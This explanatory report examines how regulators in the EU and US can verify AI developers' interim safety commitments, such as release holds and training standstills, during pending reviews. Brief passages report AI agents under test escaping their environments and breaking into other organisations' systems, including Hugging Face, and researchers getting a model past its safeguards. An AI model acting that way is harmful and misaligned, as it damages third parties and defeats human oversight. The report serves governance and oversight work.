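# Verifying AI developers' interim safety commitments while a regulatory review is pending

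## Interim commitments and the period they cover

A government review of a new AI model, or of an accident involving one, usually takes at least weeks. Until it ends, the developer may promise to keep the model off the market, stop some training or limit who uses the model, and the government has to find out whether the developer is keeping that promise. On June 26, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 family of models but, at the US government's request, at first gave access only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reports that the public got access on July 9, after officials had approved the release. During those thirteen days, officials either had some way to check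 that nobody else was using the models or relied on OpenAI's word.

A *review* is an unfinished examination of a model, an incident or a whole company by a regulator or another government body. The *developer* is the company that builds the model (EU law calls it the provider). An *interim commitment* is a promise the developer makes about its own conduct that lasts only until the review ends. A *release hold* is an interim commitment not to make a model available, or to make it available only to named recipients. GPT-5.6 was under a release hold. A *standstill* is an interim commitment to stop or freeze an activity inside the company, such as a kind of training. An *interim measure* can restrict the developer in the same ways and for the same period, but the regulator orders it and does not need the developer's agreement.

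Holds and standstills address different dangers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in 2026 two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 autonomous agents, which together broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A hold on public release would not have prevented this, because it began during the company's own testing.

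### Weights, interfaces and training

A trained model consists of its *weights*, a very long list of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own or rented computers without asking the developer. The file is big but fits on a few portable drives, and copying it leaves the original unchanged.

Most customers never receive the model's weights. They use the model through an application programming interface (API): their programs send requests to servers that the developer controls, which run the model and return its answers. The developer can log, filter or refuse each request, and can shut off the whole service within hours. Some developers instead publish their weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025, and they cannot shut off the copies that other people run.

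*Pre-training* is the long first stage of building a model, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts enormous quantities of text well. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a working model to make it follow instructions, refuse certain requests or get better at some task. It can take a few chips only a few hours, although developers now also spend a great deal of computing on later training that rewards a model for solving problems. A promise to "stop training" is hard to check unless it specifies which training, because a company could halt a large pre-training run, which is difficult to hide, and keep improving an existing model by fine-tuning.

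*Internal use* is a developer's own use of a model before or without public release, whether by its staff or by agents (programs in which a model takes a series of actions without a person directing each one). A developer can withhold a model from all customers and still use it to write code throughout the company. Whether a commitment covers such use depends on its wording.

### Where a restriction comes from

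OpenAI describes its hold on GPT-5.6 as voluntary. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with its rival Anthropic, which took its newest models offline the same month because the government had ordered it to restrict them. The two cases are less different than the word "voluntary" suggests. Two White House offices asked OpenAI for the limit, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A developer that has just seen a competitor receive an order has good reason to agree to a request.

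A developer that makes a voluntary commitment chooses its wording, which affects what others can check. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI promised a limited preview through its API and its coding agent, Codex, with wider release "in the coming weeks". It gave no end date and did not name the partners. Officials knew who the partners were and could have compared the list with actual use if OpenAI had shown them the usage records, but a promise in a blog post gives nobody a right to see those records.

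The developer may also decide what an interim commitment covers and when it ends. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea on the recommendation of the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The regulator wanted to examine how the service handled personal data. The Korea Times (2025) reported that people who already had the app or used the website could continue as before. In April, an official of the regulator said that DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads if it accepted and carried out the corrective recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily.

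A promise is stronger when the developer makes it to a body that can enforce it. In August 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, applied urgently to the High Court because the social network X was using its European users' public posts to train its AI tool, Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1 (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). RTÉ reported that X gave this undertaking to the court and that it would last until the case returned in September. On September 4 the court struck out the case because X had agreed to keep the same terms permanently, the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced.

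This puts a checker in a much better position than a blog post does, because there is an agreed text, a date on which the company must come back, and a judge who can punish a breach as contempt of court. But the regulator still cannot see the facts. X's promise was about what went into training, and nobody can establish by chatting with Grok which posts shaped its weights. EU law also allows for binding promises. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may make a developer's commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. But those commitments end the matter, so they do not cover the waiting period.

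A government restriction can be easier to check than its text suggests, as the order to Anthropic shows. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them. The order also covered internal use, since it included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. After that, any answer from Fable 5 to a customer would have been a visible sign that something was wrong. To check the narrower rule, an inspector would have needed to know the nationality of each person behind each account.

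Although this was legally an export control, it worked as an interim measure, and the government lifted it on June 30 after reviewing the problem with the company. A regulator that issues an order sets its terms, so it can require the developer to produce logs or admit inspectors. It also needs a legal ground, which in the EU means urgency and a prima facie (first-look) finding that the developer has infringed the law.

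A developer's commitments can replace a government order. According to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order restricting Anthropic after the company agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, and in his letter he reserved the right to reassess if it broke its commitments. These commitments began when the restriction ended, and they also need to be verified.

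### Why the waiting period is hard to police

Interim restrictions tend to be short. OpenAI's hold lasted thirteen days, the order to Anthropic eighteen, X's temporary undertaking twenty-seven, and DeepSeek's suspension in Korea a little over ten weeks. Final decisions take longer. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) recounts that Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban within weeks, but fined OpenAI €15 million only in December 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets rules for fining developers under the EU's AI Act, gives a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, longer than OpenAI's hold or the order to Anthropic lasted. If an inspector spends two weeks negotiating a confidentiality agreement and a login, the restriction may be over before the inspection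 starts. The arrangements for checking therefore have to exist before the restriction starts, or form part of it.

During a review, nobody has established that the developer did anything wrong, and the developer may well deny it. The order to Anthropic followed a report in which Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models, its own and other companies', and reported that many of them found the same flaws. This is the company's account of its own product, but it is a serious argument, and a regulator facing it will find on-site inspections harder to justify than it would after a final decision. The European Commission is in that position now with OpenAI and Anthropic over models that got out of their test environments. As of December 2026 it had sent the two companies only requests for information,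 and formal proceedings might open that month or in January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

The developer also holds nearly all the information. According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that her officials receive incident reports from the companies but lack the overall picture. She said they had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A developer whose agents can start work on their own may therefore sign a declaration in good faith that it has stopped some activity, and be wrong. Most thinking about verification assumes instead that the developer knows the truth and may hide it.

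Discovering a breach late may be of little use when the commitment is to withhold a model's weights. If a regulator learns on day ten that a held model is open to the public through an API, it can have the access shut off, which stops the damage from growing. If the developer has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, copies are on other people's machines and no order to the developer will bring them back. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek's app, for example, could not affect the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded. The useful checks are therefore the ones that would reveal preparations for a release, or a weakness in security, before the weights leave the developer's control.

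### Three questions for every check

The Garante took two days to determine whether DeepSeek was still offering its service in Italy. It wrote to the company on January 28, 2025, and DeepSeek replied the next day that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores and had never planned to enter the Italian market. The regulator found that the app was gone but that the website still worked, as did the service for people who had already registered. It imposed a ban on January 30. DeepSeek's statement about the stores was accurate, but it would have misled anyone who checked only the stores.

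The Garante needed only public information. The same question is much harder to answer inside a company, because a checker has to become confident that something did not happen on systems the company runs. A search that finds nothing is strong evidence only if it would probably have found the event had it happened.

A model's name is a poor guide to whether the developer is holding the model it declared. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two products built on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. A commitment that named only Mythos 5 would leave the same weights in service as Fable 5, while one that covered the weights would withdraw both products. Models also change during the review. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests) for Fable 5 during the eighteen days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "many changes"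 to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials, Stan writes. Such changes may be the purpose of the review, but a regulator who wants to compare the model at the end with the model at the start needs a fixed record of what it was on the first day.

Interim commitments often include tasks as well as abstentions. A developer may promise to test the model further, report incidents or repair a fault. Tasks are easier to check than abstentions because they leave behind reports, test results and changed software, but a checker may count the paperwork without looking at the quality of the work. In the Anthropic case, researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards themselves and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong.

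A developer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, it might deliver every promised test report on time, but the reports might cover a model that it had quietly replaced with a newer one for internal use.

### What the public record holds

No regulator appears, on the public record, to have demonstrably verified an AI developer's compliance with an interim commitment by the time the interim period ended. US officials cleared GPT-5.6, but that clearance concerned whether the model was fit for release and says little about whether access had stayed within the agreed list. The Irish case against X ended when X agreed to continue its interim commitment. Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026 over fake pornographic images and restored access after X Corp submitted a written statement. Antara reported that an official described the statement as a basis for evaluation,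 so the evaluation was to follow the end of the block.

The Korean DeepSeek case came closest. The regulator published its findings on April 24, 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily, a company that accepted its corrective recommendations had 60 days to report what it had done, and the regulator planned at least two checks of its own. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations only in part and resumed downloads on April 28, so the interim restriction ended before the regulator could learn much from its planned checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on November 27, 2025, with a finding that the regulator issued during the final round of a competition for the year's best examples of proactive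 administration. That may well reflect good work, but it is thin evidence of what the checkers examined and found.

Evidence about how well checking works therefore has to come largely from fields with longer histories. Competition authorities police companies that must stay separate until their merger is cleared, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the AI Act's procedure for commitments closely resembles the one in EU competition law. Medicines regulators put clinical trials on hold while they investigate a safety problem. Nuclear inspectors have monitored plants that a state had agreed to freeze. In each case, the restricted party had something to gain by cheating and knew more than the inspector, as an AI developer does. The comparison is weakest for model weights, because copying a file doesn't leave a shortfall that careful accounting can detect,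 as missing nuclear material does. Lessons from nuclear inspection should therefore carry over better to a developer's chips, which an inspector can count, than to the models that run on them.

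## What powers regulators have to check

The European Union has set out its powers over AI developers in far more detail than the United States has. Its AI Act contains rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and extra duties for the developers of the most advanced ones. The most advanced models may pose *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harm, for example from help with biological weapons or loss of control over the AI. The European Commission applies the rules through its AI Office and could begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Before then, the office could engage with developers only informally, according to Lawfare.

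### Documents, evaluations and fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can begin by requesting the documentation that the Act requires a developer to draw up, or any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they supply. The article sets no minimum deadline, so the Commission could in principle demand an answer within days.

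The AI Act doesn't oblige a developer to keep a promise it made in a blog post or to another government, so the Commission can demand records about the promise only if it can connect the promise to a duty in the Act. That is easiest when the developer presents the promise as a way to reduce a systemic risk, because the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. If a company tells the Commission that it is managing a hacking risk by limiting a model to a few dozen vetted customers, the customer list and access logs are directly relevant to whether it is meeting that duty.

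The AI Office can also examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model to assess compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in which case it does not have to try the documents first. In either case, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may appoint independent experts and may request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

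According to the AI Act Service Desk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to take steps to comply with certain duties in the Act, to take steps to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The last of these is the most useful for a release hold. The Commission may request it wherever this is "necessary and appropriate", and the text does not require an evaluation first. The wording does not seem to prevent the Commission from requesting a restriction that lasts only until a review ends. But the measure concerns making a model available on the market, so it does not obviously extend to training or internal use.

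The European Commission can enforce these powers with fines. Its *Article 101* caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently withheld documents, gave misleading answers, refused access to a model or failed to carry out a requested measure. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web in August 2026 that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", and that developers based in the US are still within the regulator's reach. A company that kept its hold but refused to let anyone check could therefore still be fined.

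### What evaluators can see

The Act doesn't specify what "access" means in practice, but the European Commission did in July 2026, in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Under Article 2, access may extend to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also be allowed to inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it, and may get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission's decision must specify the means of access and the time limit. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't comply by providing a connection too slow for testing. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

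Hosting infrastructure is the most valuable item on that list for someone checking a hold, because an evaluator who can see the servers can learn which models are running and which accounts are sending them requests, whereas testing a model through an API shows what it can do. However, the regulation limits access to what is appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, which are compliance and systemic risk. The Commission would have to show that the hold bears on one of the two, as it would for a document request.

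Article 2(3) allows the Commission to make the developer disable any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise, the developer could read the evaluators' prompts, learn which dangers they are probing, and patch those particular answers before the evaluation ends. But the provision can do harm when the question is whether the developer is keeping a hold, because the main evidence is the record of who used the model and when. If the developer turns logging off for an hour, neither side can show afterwards what happened in that hour. An inspector would do better to exempt only the evaluators' own accounts from logging and to record when the exemption started and stopped.

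Article 14(4) of the regulation could also suit short holds well. Under it, the Commission defines how, and for how long, a developer shares information through an API in real time or near real time. A live count of active accounts on a held model would qualify, and it would give the Commission evidence on the first day of a hold without a visit. The article covers only how information is shared, so the Commission would still need Article 91 or the developer's consent to obtain it.

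Appointing outside experts also takes time. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It normally appoints experts after a public call. It may also keep a standing list and choose from it without a new procedure, or directly appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. For a restriction that lasts two or three weeks, only the list and the panel are fast enough.

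### Restrictions before a case opens

The regulation also contains the EU's clearest basis for an interim measure against the developer of a model. Under Article 5(3), the Commission may order one before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it makes a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. The regulation lists keeping a model off the market only as an example, so a standstill on some internal activity might also qualify. The article sets no maximum duration and does not specify how the Commission should check whether the developer complies.

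A developer that received such an order might well contest its legal basis, because Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim measures. Article 101 authorises the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for fining proceedings, but a company could argue that a power to block a product before any proceedings exist goes well beyond arrangements of that kind. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request that a model be restricted or withdrawn, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. That answer is fairly persuasive for a release hold but weaker for a standstill, which Article 93 doesn't clearly cover.

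The penalty for disobeying an interim measure is also uncertain, because Article 101 does not expressly list this as finable conduct. The Commission could treat the measure as one "requested under Article 93", which Article 101 does cover, or it could fine the underlying infringement and treat the disobedience as making it more serious. Either way, it may impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A developer that broke a thirteen-day hold could therefore be fined years later.

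### Commitments that close the case

A developer under review may prefer to offer commitments, and the Commission may prefer them too, since it then has nothing to prove. But commitments that the Commission makes binding under Article 93(3) close the case, so they can't cover the waiting period. The provision also applies only to developers of models with systemic risk who offer to reduce such a risk during a *structured dialogue*, the AI Act's term for talks between the AI Office and a developer before a formal request.

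A developer can still make a promise for the duration of the talks, but it will not be binding under Article 93(3) unless the Commission adopts a decision, and the decision described there ends the inquiry. The Commission could split the matter, accepting binding commitments on one risk while continuing to investigate another. It could also copy the promised terms into a request under Article 93(1) or an order under Article 5(3), which would give them formal backing. The second option seems better suited to a short review, although an order requires that first finding of an infringement, which a cooperative developer will not want on record.

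Under Article 6(2) of the implementing regulation, the Commission may reopen a closed case if a developer does not respect binding commitments, if a requested measure proves ineffective, if the closing decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the systemic risks change significantly. This gives the Commission a reason to keep checking after the case ends. It is also a reason to get precise written answers during the review, because a false answer can be a ground for reopening.

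### Entering a developer's premises

The articles on general-purpose models don't give the Commission a right to enter a developer's office. Its officials can demand documents and get very deep remote access, but the developer learns of each request before it has to comply and so has time to prepare. Unannounced inspections are the traditional remedy. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general EU law on checking products after they reach the market, requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities the power to carry out such inspections and to enter any premises that a company uses for its business. The authorities can also acquire samples "under a cover identity", which for an online service would presumably mean opening an account without revealing who they are.

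Until 2026 these were essentially powers of national authorities. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, gave the AI Office the same powers over certain AI *systems*. The Act distinguishes a system, such as a chatbot application, from the model underneath it. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office now has sole charge of systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude applications. There are exceptions, such as products that have their own safety laws. The AI Office also has sole charge of systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

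*Article 75a*, on the site where the non-profit Future of Life Institute hosts the Act's text, lists broad inspection powers. Officials may enter business premises, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection needs. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge may ask what grounds the office has for its suspicion but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The office does not have to open a formal investigation first. It must explain the purpose and the possible fines when it conducts the inspection, but nothing in the article requires it to warn the company earlier, so it can arrive unannounced in cases that concern AI systems.

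The right of entry would help only sometimes in checking an interim commitment, because it covers premises "located in the Union", and the engineers and computers that matter to a hold by OpenAI or Anthropic are largely in the United States. An inspector in a European office might find sales and policy staff and, with luck, an employee who can log in to the company's internal systems. Distance matters less for records, since the 2019 regulation lets authorities demand documents wherever the company stores them. Article 74 of the AI Act also lets authorities inspect remotely.

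A second limit is that the AI Office may use these powers to supervise an AI system's compliance with the Act, but many of the Act's duties on systems do not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the same amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products. Some prohibitions do apply, including one that took effect on December 2, 2026. It bans systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems whose developers failed to install adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. If X promised to keep Grok from making such images during a review, the AI Office could plausibly inspect X's European premises to check. No comparable rule about systems covers a promise to withhold a new model from release, and a model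 that has never been part of a product may fall outside these provisions altogether.

If inspectors found evidence about the model while examining the product, they could perhaps use it, because Article 75a restricts the information they collect to the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the rules on models. A developer would object that the office had used one power to avoid the limits of another, and the outcome would depend on how closely the inspection kept to its declared subject.

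Unlike the rules on models, the rules on systems let the AI Office order a company to retain any data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance, and they state what happens if a company breaks a commitment. The retention power would prevent a developer from letting its logs expire during a review. Commitments still close a case, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75b AI Act Commitments* sets out, and the office may reopen it if the company acts against them. But under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*, the office must also adopt a formal decision of non-compliance when it finds such a breach. It can add fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income until the company complies. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the daily penalty could reach roughly €1.4 million. The contrast with Article 101 weakens the argument that breaking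 a binding commitment on a model is automatically finable, because lawmakers named that breach where they wanted it punished.

National regulators who suspect one of these systems must ask the AI Office to act. The Office has up to four months to tell them whether it will, longer than any of the interim restrictions on OpenAI, Anthropic, X or DeepSeek lasted.

### Models still in testing

The EU can use its powers over models only where the AI Act applies, and the Act may not apply to a model that the developer is still testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers consider this testing exempt from the Act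 under that article.

According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase. The Act becomes applicable, however, if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who describe a somewhat different route, in which the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

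The lawyers' reading of the exemption is the plainer one, because the exemption covers testing as an activity and has no clause about tests that go wrong. The official can reply that an agent attacking a real company's servers is no longer only under test. The exception for real-world conditions gives some support to that reply, although its drafters had planned trials in mind. The Commission's position is sensible for accidents but awkward for standstills, because even on the official's account the Commission has no authority over a model that stays inside the laboratory. A developer could promise to stop training a dangerous model, break the promise the next day and remain outside the Act until something escaped the laboratory.

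The outcome of the dispute also determines whether the Commission can impose a standstill. An interim measure under Article 5(3) requires a prima facie infringement of the Act, and a company cannot infringe a law that doesn't yet apply to what it is doing. The Commission's best argument would rely on the duties attached to models already on sale. If a developer uses an unreleased model to modify or run a released one, those duties could give the Commission a reason to ask about both.

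### The United States

The US federal government has asked developers to cooperate, mainly through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help the government choose those partners.

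The 30-day window was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The window is more than twice as long as the hold on GPT-5.6, but the order describes it as a period of access for the government. The order does not require the developer to wait if officials dislike what they find, and it provides no way to check who else is using the model in the meantime.

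Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It does not prohibit these measures, so agencies keep any powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. The framework is therefore voluntary for US developers, but the government has shown it can act under a different law. Export controls can stop access to models, but they were not designed for inspecting how a company trains or uses them.

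CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on August 3 that a White House official had confirmed the administration had finalised the framework, but gave no details of its contents. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it requires developers to show their access logs or report a change of partners, or whether it sets any consequence for releasing early.

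In October, Mingyan Liu criticised the order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) because the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. Liu also objected that there are no established criteria for a "trusted partner". Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

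The proposals are about judging models, but they would also help with checking holds. If the criteria were published, anyone who obtained a list of partners could tell whether a company on it met them. The research centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, so the government would not have to spend the first weeks of a hold arranging them. Liu concedes that another assessor adds time but calls the delay manageable. In a window of at most 30 days, the delay would be noticeable unless the assessors worked alongside the agencies from the start.

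State law requires developers to disclose more. As signed in September 2025, California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

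SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so if a company added a rule for release holds to its framework, the attorney general could enforce what had been a voluntary practice. California would still need to learn of any breach, and the law gives it no right to test a model or enter a laboratory. The summaries the state receives every three months may describe holds that ended weeks earlier.

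New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's approach more closely, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's ordinary one. The law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

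### What a regulator can get by agreement

A regulator with no statutory power can still ask for access, and developers often agree, if slowly. Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to let the EU examine its Mythos model after months of requests, The Next Web reports. The Commission's powers were due to take effect less than two months later, which may have helped, although there is no evidence that it did. After the agent incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and turned to formal requests. The US government had somewhat better results in June, when OpenAI shared its partners' details with officials and Anthropic let government researchers test its new safeguards while it was trying to get an order lifted.

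An agreement can allow more checks than the EU's statute does. A developer can consent to visits at its American offices, a continuous feed of access logs, or questions about a model still in testing, which avoids the disputes over territory and the research exemption. It can also agree to keep its records until the review ends. In return, it will want protection for its secrets. EO 14409 makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but it creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court. A developer therefore has good reason to want these protections in a separate signed contract, and negotiating one from scratch could take up much of a short hold.

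A regulator that relies on voluntary answers cannot punish a developer for refusing to answer, but it may still be able to punish one for lying. When the AI Office supervises AI systems, it can send a company what the Act calls a simple request. The company is free to ignore the request but risks a fine if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even if the person did not have to answer. A voluntary commitment is therefore more useful to a regulator if the developer also answers specific written questions about it, with a named person responsible for the answers.

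Regulators' other source of pressure is control over how the review ends. If officials can refuse to clear a model or can keep an export restriction in place, they can insist on seeing the logs first. If the developer may release the model whenever it likes, as it may under EO 14409 unless another law applies, it mainly loses goodwill by refusing to show them.

| Regime | Documents | Model access | Entry | Interim orders | Penalties |
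|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Anything needed to assess compliance | Up to employee level, including weights and hosting infrastructure | No express power | Yes, if urgent and with a prima facie infringement | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; breach of an interim measure not named |
| EU, AI systems built on the developer's own model | Yes, with orders to retain records | Access to and explanations of the system | Unannounced, at business premises in the EU | Can restrict or withdraw a system, without a prior hearing if urgent | Fines, including for broken commitments; daily penalties up to 5% of average daily turnover or income |
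| US federal | Voluntary under EO 14409 | Voluntary, up to 30 days | None under EO 14409 | None under EO 14409; export controls used in June 2026 | None under EO 14409; separate penalties under export law |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | None | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | None | None | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

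## Writing a commitment that can be checked

A regulator that can read every log on a developer's servers still needs a rule to compare the logs with. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restraints in one essay, and reporters disagreed about what they covered. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to the release of the company's latest model. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had separately postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also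 treats the training delay and the release pause as different steps, which is almost certainly correct.

Anthropic chose these steps itself and did not pledge them to a regulator reviewing the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls them "voluntary and unilateral". Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. The company therefore owed nobody any evidence. But the announcement combines a release hold, a limit on internal use and a standstill that the company might extend, and a developer could easily make a regulator an offer in similar words.

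An inspector could test very little of Anthropic's commitment. The release pause lasts until Anthropic has improved the classifiers that block misuse, and Anthropic judges when they are good enough. Amodei did not say how many users the limit on internal use would allow. He wrote that the company would extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

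Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, adds that no outsider saw the original November date and that none will see the day training starts. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, before listing its shares, provides some outside evidence because it already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blogger accepts that the company moved something. But nobody can verify a delay without seeing the earlier plan. If Anthropic had promised to start no large pre-training run before January 15, an inspector would need only the date the first run started.

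Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, made a similar complaint about the temporary slowdowns of summer 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Which model the promise covers

The safest way to identify a model is by its weights, since a developer can sell the same weights under several names, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a developer rarely has just one set of weights. Developers regularly save snapshots called *checkpoints* during training, and one from the day before training ended may behave almost exactly like the finished model. They also make compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware by rounding off the weights, which changes nearly every number in the file but not much of what the model can do. Fine-tuning also produces a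 new file, which the developer may give a new name.

A commitment can define the models it covers by ancestry. It would apply to the file that the developer declares on the first day, every checkpoint from the same training run, and any model that the developer makes by altering or further training one of them. The clause has to mention checkpoints because a ban on "derived models" would miss earlier snapshots, which do not derive from the finished model. Ancestry is fairly easy to check, since further training has to start from an existing file and a well-kept job record shows which one.

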